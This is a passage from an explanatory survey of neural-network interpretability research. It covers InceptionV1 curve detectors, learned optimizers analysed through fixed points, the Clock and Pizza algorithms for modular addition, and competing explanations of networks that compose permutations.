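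Equal sampling, however, makes the neuron look more selective for curves than it is. The neuron is active in only about 11 per cent of cases, and then usually weakly. The team therefore also multiplied each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the resulting total.

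That leaves a large remainder, which the team attributed to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Cammarata found faint curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of images, because he began to see afterimages. When the team visualized which inputs had excited the neuron, many "unrelated" images appeared to contain subtle curves. The team's explanation is plausible, but the visualizations are built from the neuron's own weights, so they are likely to look curved whatever the photograph shows. Labels from a second person would have been better evidence. Olah and colleagues concede that their arguments do not fully rule out a rare second kind of stimulus.

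A neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, partly supports the objection, because drawings alone would have led to the wrong description of it. On drawn curves, it looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, which explains those responses.

The drawings also revealed a weakness in the curve detectors. The heatmaps contain thin wisps, where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moves the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and found the same problem as early as the network's second layer. They had varied only orientation and curvature, and they expected to find worse cases among all possible changes to the pixels. A smooth formula for the response could therefore get the overall shape right and still be badly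 wrong about a particular drawing.

### Building the detectors by hand

The weights suggest a simple design. Early layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to edges and small striped patches. The network combines these filters into line detectors, then line detectors into early curve detectors, and finally line and early curve detectors into the final curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights follow the tangent of the line or curve being detected.

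Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this design in *Curve Circuits* by building a replica by hand. They wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, around 50,000 parameters, without copying the trained values. This was manageable because rotating one pattern gives the weights for a whole family of neurons. They then showed the same drawn curves to both networks and found that the hand-built neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

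The replica handles changes of colour and texture less well. The design therefore explains the response to clean drawings but omits other things the trained weights do. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. The team had expected to spend a week on the curve family, but even this partial account took months.

The design does not seem unique to InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression from lines to curves in a vision transformer, which processes images with attention instead of convolution.

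Later work gave more reason to doubt that neurons are the right units. The ten detectors leave two large gaps in the circle of orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and repeated the drawn-curve test on the resulting features. Some matched the known neurons, and others filled gaps. One double curve neuron split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double one. The leftover weakened when Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, which suggests that it was partly a product of the method.

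*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) goes further and replaces the family with a single block, a group of directions that the method treats as one feature. The block stays active at every orientation and represents the angle as a position on a closed loop. On this view, the ten neurons each represent part of one continuous variable. The line-to-curve design could still be correct, but written as an algorithm it would use one angle instead of the ten separate detectors that Cammarata and his colleagues used.

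### Networks that train other networks

During training, an optimizer takes the gradient g for each network parameter and returns a change Δx to that parameter. The gradient is the rate at which the loss, or error, rises as the parameter increases. The simplest rule is gradient descent, Δx = −αg, where α is the learning rate. Engineers usually prefer refinements such as momentum, RMSProp or Adam.

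Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied optimizers that were themselves trained. A recurrent network receives the gradient, updates its list of activations h, which the researchers call the optimizer's state, and computes the change from the new state:

h′ = F(h, g)

Δx = w·h′

The same network handles every parameter separately. The researchers trained it by running it for 200 steps on sample problems and adjusting its weights to lower the average loss over the run. They did this for four tasks: linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a two-variable function with a curved valley), a classifier with 8,577 parameters, and a digit-reading network with 82,250.

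On all four tasks, the learned optimizer achieved a lower average loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though the researchers had tuned each of these by trying 2,500 settings. Fast early progress lowers the average, and on linear regression momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run. But the advantage still raised the question of whether the network had combined known techniques or found new ones.

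### Plotting the update against the gradient

To find out, the researchers held the state h fixed, varied g and plotted Δx. This is a response curve, and they call it the update function. However many activations h contains, the plot has one input and one output, so it can sit next to the same plot for a familiar method:

| Method | Δx plotted against g |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | A straight line through zero with slope −α |
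| Gradient clipping | Straight in the middle, flat at both ends |
| Momentum | A straight line that shifts up or down with the history of gradients |
| RMSProp | A line that becomes steeper or shallower with the history of gradients |

The steepness of the curve at g = 0 is the effective learning rate, because it measures how strongly the optimizer reacts to a small gradient.

Clipping is the easiest mechanism to recognise. The learned update functions flatten for large gradients, so one extreme gradient cannot move a parameter too far. This rarely matters on linear regression, where nearly all gradients fall in the straight part of the curve, but on the Rosenbrock function a small but significant share reach the flat ends. For the digit-reading task the curve bends back, so a very large gradient produces a smaller change than a moderately large one. The researchers saw this in several separately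 trained optimizers and could not explain it.

Momentum and RMSProp depend on past gradients, but a single plot shows only one state. To explain these two mechanisms, the researchers needed to know how the state changes over time.

### Fixed points and momentum

A fixed point is a state that the network stays in for as long as the gradient keeps some constant value g\*:

F(h\*, g\*) ≈ h\*

The researchers searched for such states numerically, by minimising the squared distance between F(h, g\*) and h. David Sussillo and Omri Barak had used fixed points in 2013 to work out how recurrent networks solve simple tasks. The method works because any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. Near h\*, the motion of the state splits into independent directions, and along each one the position v follows the rule

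v′ = βv + αg + constant

Here β is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the table of slopes showing how each activation in the new state depends on each activation in the old one. Apart from the constant, momentum accumulates past gradients in the same way. The size of β determines how long a gradient affects the state. With β = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the effect remains after ten steps, and with β = 0.5 only about 0.1 per cent.

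On three of the tasks, with the gradient held at zero, every run converged to a single fixed point. Near it, the states lay roughly along a line, and moving along the line shifted the update function up or down, as momentum would. One or two outlying eigenvalues accounted for this effect. The digit-reading optimizer was more complicated, with several directions that each behaved like momentum at a different speed.

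The best test came from an optimizer for linear regression that performed no better than momentum. Its main eigenvalue and the corresponding learning rate matched the best settings for ordinary momentum, which can also be derived mathematically. In something close to a substitution test, running only the motion along this eigenvalue's direction, without the rest of the network, reproduced the full optimizer's behavior almost exactly. With further training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum, so the explanation is most complete for the earlier network, which had not found a new algorithm.

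### Schedules, and the mechanism the researchers called new

Engineers often change the learning rate during training, for instance by raising it and then lowering it. To look for such a schedule, the researchers fed the optimizer gradients of zero. Its state still moved from the starting point towards the fixed point. This movement was orthogonal to w, so it didn't change the parameters, but it did change the slope of the update function. The effective learning rate rose and then fell without any information from the problem. A clear schedule appeared on linear regression and digit reading but not on the other two tasks.

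They found the mechanism they called new by holding the gradient at values other than zero. Each value had its own fixed point, and together these points formed an S-shaped curve. Small gradients correspond to the middle of the S, large positive ones to one end and large negative ones to the other. The update function becomes shallower towards either end. If large gradients continue for several steps, they move the state towards an end of the S and the effective learning rate drops. When the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the learning rate recovers.

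RMSProp also takes smaller steps after large gradients, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues claim that the learned optimizer does so in a new way. RMSProp divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, whereas the learned optimizer has no such division and relies on where its state is heading.

The two mechanisms should behave differently when gradients alternate in sign. RMSProp squares each gradient, which removes the sign, so it reacts the same way to 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5, −5, 5, −5. In the learned optimizer, positive and negative gradients pull the state towards opposite ends of the S. Alternating gradients should therefore keep the state nearer the middle and the learning rate higher, unless the state can cross from one end to the other in a single step.

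The S-curve may also explain part of the learned optimizers' advantage. Their lowest learning rates roughly match the best fixed rate for momentum. The researchers suggest that momentum must always use a low rate in case a large gradient arrives, while the learned optimizers can use a higher rate and lower it when one does.

The digit-reading optimizer adapts its learning rate differently. Even when the gradient is zero, it has a line of fixed points, each with its own learning rate. It ends up using lower rates for biases than for weights, and higher rates for later layers than for earlier ones. Gradient sizes differ between these groups at the start of training, and the optimizer may use this difference to set the rates, but the researchers stress that the evidence is only correlational.

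They also say they lack a complete picture of how the mechanisms work together. They reduced only one network, the optimizer that copied momentum, to a short formula that could replace it. They propose symbolic regression, an automatic search for simple equations that fit data, as one way to find formulas for the others.

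## Networks that add, 2022–2023

Addition is easier to study this way than optimization. Every input has one right answer, and a small network has few enough inputs that researchers can try them all. They can also compare the network's method with the several ways people already know to add. In two cases in 2022 and 2023, the network did not use the method that was expected.

### Binary addition without carrying

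Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, called bits, and each place is worth twice the one to its right. A textbook adder works from right to left. At each place, a few logic gates add the two bits and the carry from the previous place, producing one bit of the answer and a new carry. In 11111111 + 00000001, the carry has to pass through all eight places.

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* (2023), Casey Primozic trained a network to take two 8-bit numbers and return the last eight bits of their sum. Primozic expected it to learn a circuit that passes carries from one place to the next, and thought this might need at least eight layers. But after repeatedly removing layers and neurons, Primozic found that a network with three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons could still learn to add perfectly. This network had only 422 parameters and too few layers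 to move a carry one place at a time.

The weights looked random at first, except that many were close to round numbers such as 0.5 or −0.25. Primozic set these to the round values, trained the network further to correct the resulting errors, and repeated the process until a pattern appeared. In one neuron of the first layer, the weights on the first five bits of each number are about 0.06, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, apart from one reversed sign, and the other three are 0. The rounding may have helped produce these neat values, but some weights that it didn't affect also roughly double, such as 0.37, 0.73 and 1.46.

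Digital-to-analogue converters, the circuits that turn a stored recording into a voltage for a loudspeaker, use the same doubling. Each bit is worth twice the one to its right, so a sum with doubling weights turns a row of bits into a single quantity. Including the bits of a second number in the sum, with the same weights, adds the two numbers without any carrying. For example, 3 is 0011 and 6 is 0110. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first contributes 2 + 1 and the second 4 + 2, for a total of 9.

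The network then has to turn this quantity back into bits. Primozic increased the inputs step by step and plotted the outputs of several first-layer neurons. The curves were waves, three of them with periods of 4, 8 and 32. When we count upwards in binary, the second bit from the right repeats every 4 numbers (0, 0, 1, 1), the third every 8 and the fifth every 32, so a single wave with the right period can supply one bit of the answer. For example, the number 9 falls in the first half of a cycle of 8, so its third bit is 0, and in the second half of a cycle of 16, so its fourth bit is 1. The later layers mostly combine these waves and flatten them until they are close to the two target values.

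Instead of ReLU, Primozic used a custom activation function in the first layer. It was designed for logic and looks like one flattened period of a sine wave, which makes the waves less surprising. A version retrained with an actual sine function worked in much the same way, with weights that were fractions of π. The explanation fits the weights and the response curves, but Primozic did not test it with ablation or substitution, and said the solution might be a fluke of the architecture.

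### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition starts again from 0 at a fixed number p, so with p = 7, 5 + 4 is 2. In January 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported that a small transformer trained on this task first memorised its examples and then, much later, began to answer new ones correctly, which they called grokking. According to Quanta Magazine, they discovered this by accident when a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop the training. The network's internal representations of the numbers formed a circle, but their paper did not explain how the network used it.

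Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum gave an explanation in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). Nanda, Chan and colleagues tested it in more detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their main network was a transformer with one attention layer followed by 512 ReLU neurons. They set p to 113 and trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

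The network receives each number only as a label, with no sign that 6 comes after 5. For each label, it looks up a learned list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. Any regularity in the embeddings must therefore come from training.

When the researchers plotted attention shares and neuron activations for every pair (a, b), the patterns repeated at regular intervals. This suggested Fourier analysis, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For example, the list 3, 1, −1, 1 is a constant 1 plus twice the cosine wave 1, 0, −1, 0. A wave's frequency is the number of full cycles it completes over the list, which is one for this cosine. A list of 113 numbers needs a constant and 56 frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine. That makes 113 terms for 113 numbers, so the rewriting is a change of coordinates that loses no information.

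In these coordinates, embeddings without any periodic structure would spread roughly evenly over all the frequencies. The trained embeddings had noticeable amounts of only six, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine and a sine of the same frequency k give each number a position on a circle,

a → (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

With k = 1, the numbers go round in order. With k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before it.

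### The Clock algorithm

Once each number is an angle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network doesn't store the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines, but school trigonometry gives the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the network multiplies these by the fixed numbers cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adds the results, which gives

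Clock logit = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Wrapping round at p needs no extra step, because going once round the circle returns to the same point. Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication, but the later name Clock is more common.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong answer. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, which is almost one full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. When the network adds the two waves, the wrong answer scores about 0.01 and the correct one scores 2. Other wrong answers score well at both frequencies, so the network needs more waves to rule them out.

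The difficult step for a network is multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), since both depend on the input, but attention can do this. In each of the four attention heads, the share of attention given to the first number was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. In two heads, this share multiplied sines and cosines of the same frequency to give the products that Clock needs. The other two heads mostly made the embeddings larger.

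### Testing Clock on the trained weights

Clock predicts the weights and activations at each step. For example, the weights from the neurons to the logits should vary with c only as cosines and sines of the key frequencies. The ten waves from the five key frequencies together reproduced the table of weights with an error below 0.55 per cent of its overall size.

Each of those ten waves has a matching combination of neurons, which should equal cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) up to a constant. For the cosine at frequency 14, the researchers measured

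44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)

plus smaller terms. The trigonometric identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these are nearly that. A single term in cos(w(a+b)) explained 93.2 per cent of the variance here, meaning the share of the variation in the measured values that the formula reproduces. For the other nine combinations the figure was between 93.5 and 98.2 per cent. Most individual neurons were simple too. In 433 of the 512, a formula using the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

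The researchers then replaced parts of the network with these formulas and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with five Clock terms | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten combinations of neurons | 5.27 |

The most impressive result is that replacing about 1.4 million logits with the five Clock terms, a formula with five fitted numbers, improves the network's performance. Whatever Clock leaves out seems to be mostly noise. Removing the ten combinations makes the network worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three or four key frequencies each and passed similar tests.

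Because the researchers knew the key frequencies, they could also look for Clock in partly trained copies of the network. Clock formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the network still performed poorly on new pairs. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

Only two attention units formed products, each for one frequency, so the ReLU neurons must have supplied the products for at least three of the five frequencies. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that Nanda and colleagues described these neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

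### The same circles with different outputs

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Fixed attention can add the two embeddings but cannot multiply them. Both networks learned the task and placed their numbers on circles, so someone looking only at the embeddings would probably have concluded that both used Clock.

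For the correct answer c, a + b − c is zero, so Clock predicts the same logit for every pair of inputs a and b. In the network with fixed attention, this logit instead depended strongly on the difference a − b.

To see why, suppose that the network averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle. The identities for adding two cosines and two sines turn this midpoint into

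cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum of a and b. The number in front depends only on their difference, and its size is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The midpoint is near the edge when a and b are close together on the circle and near the centre when they are nearly opposite.

The direction has only half the angle the network needs. Write r for the number in front and t for the angle w(a+b)/2, so the midpoint is (r·cos t, r·sin t). The network can double the angle approximately by using absolute values:

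|r·cos t| − |r·sin t| = |r|·(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |r|·cos(2t)

The approximation is rough. At t = 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54 times |r| instead of 0.71, but it has the right sign and the right peaks. Measuring along axes turned by 45 degrees gives |r|·sin(2t) in the same way. Since 2t is w(a+b), the last step is the same as in Clock:

Pizza logit = |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Taking the absolute value also discards the sign of r, which is useful because two pairs with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. Zhong and colleagues named the procedure Pizza because the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie in the same two opposite slices of the disc.

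The extra factor doesn't depend on exactly how the neurons double the angle. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric sum of the sines and cosines of two angles has the cosine of half their difference as a factor. A network that first adds its embeddings therefore tends to produce this factor, and Zhong and colleagues treat it as the mark of the Pizza algorithm.

A small example with p = 7 and k = 1 shows the difference. The pairs (2, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 5) all add up to 5:

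| Pair | Places apart on the circle | Clock logit for 5 | Pizza logit for 5 | Pizza's lead over the best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| (1, 4) | 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| (0, 5) | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

The numbers 0 and 5 are only two places apart because the circle joins 6 back to 0. Pizza multiplies the scores of right and wrong answers by the same factor, so the right answer still comes first in all three cases. But the right answer's lead shrinks in Pizza, while in Clock it is always 0.38. On a circle of 12 numbers, Pizza fails completely for 1 and 7, 2 and 8, or 3 and 9, because each pair has its midpoint exactly at the centre, although the sums are different.

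### Two measures for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues wanted to classify many networks automatically, so they turned their two observations into numbers.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In Clock, the gradient for a depends on b and the gradient for b depends on a, so the two usually differ. On a single circle, their similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs.

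The network with fixed attention scored 99.37 per cent, and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.36 per cent. The high score rules out Clock but is weak evidence for Pizza in particular, because a network that starts by adding its embeddings responds in almost the same way to a change in either one, whatever it does next. The lower score is well above 0, so the network with ordinary attention does not follow the Clock formula exactly.

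Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. For each difference, the researchers take the standard deviation of this logit over all pairs with that difference. They average these values and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A score near 0 means the difference determines the logit, as in Pizza, and a score near 1 means it has almost no influence. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. A perfect Clock would have no score, because its correct logits would all be equal, making both standard deviations zero. In practice, the measure relies on variation that the Clock formula doesn't predict.

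If the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify Pizza and gradient symmetricity only to rule out Clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that both kinds of network run the same algorithm. They recalculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and outputs and found that neither measure always separates networks with fixed attention from those with ordinary attention.

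### Isolating one circle

Each network uses several circles at once, so the outputs of one can hide the errors of another. Zhong and colleagues therefore replaced the embeddings with a version that kept only one circle, a method they called circle isolation.

With one circle, the accuracy of the fixed-attention network fell to 32.8 per cent. It dropped to zero at certain values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm when two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. For example, numbers that differ by 26 are almost half a turn apart on the circle with k = 17, and the Pizza factor is only 0.03. On the network's circle with k = 3, the factor for the same numbers is 0.53, so the second circle can compensate for the first. Accuracy rose to 91.4 per cent with three circles. The network with ordinary attention had no such weakness at particular differences and reached 100 per cent with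 three circles.

The researchers also compared both formulas with all 205,379 logits of the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time:

| Circle | Variance explained by Clock | Variance explained by Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| k = 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| k = 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| k = 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The Clock and Pizza formulas differ only by the factor |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, so Clock would explain about 80 per cent of the variance even in a network that followed Pizza perfectly. Clock's 75 per cent is therefore not evidence that the network partly follows Clock. The relevant evidence is that Pizza explains nearly all of the variance that Clock leaves unexplained.

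The fixed-attention network had also learned a second set of circles that compensate for Pizza's weak point. Each has twice the frequency of one of the main circles, so numbers that are opposite on the main circle nearly coincide on the second. There the midpoint already points at the angle w(a+b), so the network doesn't need to double it. The formula for this contribution is

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

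and it explained more than 97 per cent of the variance when the researchers isolated the extra circles. For (2, 3), (1, 4) and (0, 5) in the small example, it gives −0.62, 0.90 and 0.22. Adding 0.4 times these values to the Pizza logits produces 0.65, 0.58 and 0.71, which are nearly equal, as Clock's would be.

The extra circles in the network that Zhong and colleagues studied had become almost unnecessary by the end of training, and removing them reduced accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. But Yip and colleagues found that the same kind of compensation can bring the logits of supposed Pizza networks closer to Clock's, so an even set of logits is not enough to show that a network multiplies.

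### Reading Pizza from the weights

To check the mechanism, Zhong and colleagues examined a simpler network without attention, which added the two embeddings and passed them through two layers of ReLU neurons. The second layer's ReLU was unnecessary, since removing it left accuracy at 100 per cent and slightly lowered the loss.

They then rewrote the remaining weight tables using the directions of the embedding circles as coordinates. In these coordinates, most neurons had large weights for only one circle, so the circles hardly interfered with one another. For the first circle, the researchers listed the weights and biases of all 44 neurons. One neuron, for instance, computed ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), where x and y are the coordinates of the summed embeddings. When they moved the point (x, y) around a circle of radius 1, the combined output of the 44 neurons was close to 8·cos(2t +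 2), where t is the point's angle. Apart from the constant factor and phase shift, this is the angle doubling that Pizza requires.

The real circuit is thus more complicated than the difference of two absolute values, but it does the same job. Substituting numbers into the 44 terms confirms that the angle doubles, but it doesn't explain why so many uneven terms add up to a cosine. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a clue to which part of ReLU matters. Trained two-layer networks still added perfectly after researchers replaced ReLU with many other functions, and the paper attributes this to the even part of the function, which treats z and −z alike. For ReLU, the even part is |z|/2, half the absolute value that Pizza needs.

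### Which networks learn which algorithm

To find where one algorithm gives way to the other, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α between 0 and 1. They replaced each attention table M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table of ones, so α = 0 gives fixed attention and α = 1 gives ordinary attention. They trained many one-layer networks with random values of α and widths from 32 to 512. Among those with circular embeddings, low rates mostly produced Pizza and high rates mostly produced Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate before they switched to Clock. The researchers' explanation is that the layers other than attention become more capable as a network widens, while each attention share is still a single number.

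This trend implies that a wide enough network should learn Pizza even with ordinary attention. The researchers found such a network at a width of 1,024 and α = 1, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. It took them several tries, so Pizza is possible in this setting but may not be usual. Still, the result is better evidence than the original comparison, because this architecture doesn't force the network to treat the two embeddings alike.

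Some networks may mix the algorithms, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Many others have no circles. Of the one-layer networks that answered every held-out pair correctly, 34.31 per cent had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was about 6 to 12 per cent. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Ziming Liu, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that about 40 per cent of the learned algorithms were varieties of Clock or Pizza; the team could not decipher the rest.

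## Several explanations for one network, 2023–2026

A formula can fit a network's outputs closely and still describe the wrong steps. Yip and colleagues found a clear case in a transformer with fixed attention. Its attention layer can only average the two embeddings, as in the Pizza algorithm, yet the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. In 2023 and 2024, three teams also each published a different explanation of networks that combine permutations, although the networks they studied had the same design.

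### A group with six members

A group is a set of operations that includes the result of doing any one after any other, an operation that changes nothing, and an inverse for each operation, which undoes it. For example, the six ways to rearrange three objects at the corners A, B and C of an equilateral triangle form a group. The notation xy means doing y first and then x. The order can matter. If we swap the objects at A and B, then the objects at B and C, the object that started at A ends up at C. If we do the swaps in the reverse order, it ends up at B.

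A representation assigns a matrix, a square table of numbers, to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. In this example, every rearrangement is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, so 2×2 matrices are enough. The trace of a matrix, the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal, is 2 for the operation that changes nothing, 0 for each of the three swaps and −1 for each of the two rotations.

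A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the two rearrangements that leave the object at A in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed operation gives a coset. If the fixed operation comes second, the cosets sort the six rearrangements by where the object at A ends up. If it comes first, they sort them by which object arrives at A.

The networks had a harder version of this task. They received two of the 120 permutations of five objects, as labels without any structure, and had to name the combined permutation. Each hidden neuron looks up one number for the left permutation x and one for the right permutation y, and computes

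ReLU(L(x) + R(y))

### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. In their account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for a possible answer c. The trace of the final matrix is the logit for c. It is highest for the right answer, because the final matrix is then the identity. Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

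In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. One representation assigns each permutation +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, while the other assigns it a 4×4 matrix. When they replaced certain combinations of neurons with the exact entries of the product matrices, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Removing the combinations for the 4×4 product raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

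They did not explain the multiplication itself. An ordinary product of two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a single ReLU neuron cannot do any of them. The product accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in the neurons for the 4×4 representation, while the two separate input matrices accounted for 77 per cent. The ablation showed that the network depends on the 11 per cent, but not how the neurons produce it.

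In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network and plotted L(x) and R(y) for individual neurons. The values fell into a few tight clusters, and the inputs in each cluster formed a coset of some subgroup.

The triangle shows how such a neuron can be useful. Let the corners A, B and C have heights 1, 0 and −1. Let L(x) be the height of the corner whose object x moves to B, and let R(y) be minus the height of the corner to which y moves the object at A. If the two corners are the same, xy moves the object at A to B, and L(x) and R(y) add to zero. So if the neuron is active, xy does not move the object at A to B. ReLU also gives zero when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed for those cases. With five objects there are 25 such facts to check, and together they identify any permutation.

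Stander and colleagues identified the subgroup each neuron used by searching all 156 for the one whose cosets left the least variation in the neuron's values. More than 99 per cent of neurons met their criterion for a coset neuron. Removing the other neurons changed the accuracy of only two of the 128 networks, by no more than two percentage points.

They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the single-number representation. They also explained the traces another way: if the network counts how many cosets ab and c share, its logits will still resemble traces. In the triangle, the number of objects that ab and c move to the same corner is always the trace plus 1. The fit between logits and traces therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

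### Points that the matrices permute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The triangle's matrices move corners onto corners. The 4×4 matrices for five objects do the same with five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The heights in the example above are the corners' positions along one direction, so the same neuron is both built from a representation and constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form.

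To find this structure, they first fitted each neuron's weights with the entries of a representation's matrices, which gave three small tables per neuron, two for the inputs and one for the output. By analogy with Yip and colleagues' work on modular addition, they guessed that the output table would be proportional to the product of the input tables, and it was. They then found that each table was a single column multiplied by a single row. When they clustered these rows and columns, they found only a few distinct points, which the matrices permuted.

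The full circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, so the triangle needs nine. The neuron for corners P and Q compares the corner that x moves to P with the corner that y moves Q to. When it is active, it lowers the logit of every answer that moves Q to P and raises the other logits by half as much. With heights of 1, 0 and −1, the correct answer gets a logit of 2 for every x and y, and the five wrong answers get 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1.

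The network does not need to multiply matrices to find the correct answer, which gets the highest score because no active neuron lowers it. If the correct answer moves Q to P, the two heights cancel and the neuron is inactive. A wrong answer puts at least one object at a corner the neurons have ruled out.

This also explains why, in the first study, networks learned one of the group's two 4×4 representations far more often than the other. The common one needs at least five points, which take 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten points, which take 100 neurons.

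Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with experiments on whole networks. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups that could give useful cosets, so those networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The results were similar:

| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
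| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Wu and colleagues' circuit can also explain why the last change greatly reduced the loss, a result that had looked like especially good evidence for cosets. ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|, and in their circuit the z terms add up to zero. Replacing ReLU(z) with |z| therefore doubles the remaining terms, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

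### Ranking explanations by proof

Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to prove how accurate a network must be. Their program takes the trained weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. This guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. The program works in four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
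2. Calculate the smallest lead of the correct answer over any wrong one in the ideal network.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate a limit on how far the trained network's logits can differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the difference.

In the triangle example, the lead is 1.5 for every pair. If every logit in a trained network is within 0.7 of its ideal value, the correct answer therefore still has the highest logit for every pair.

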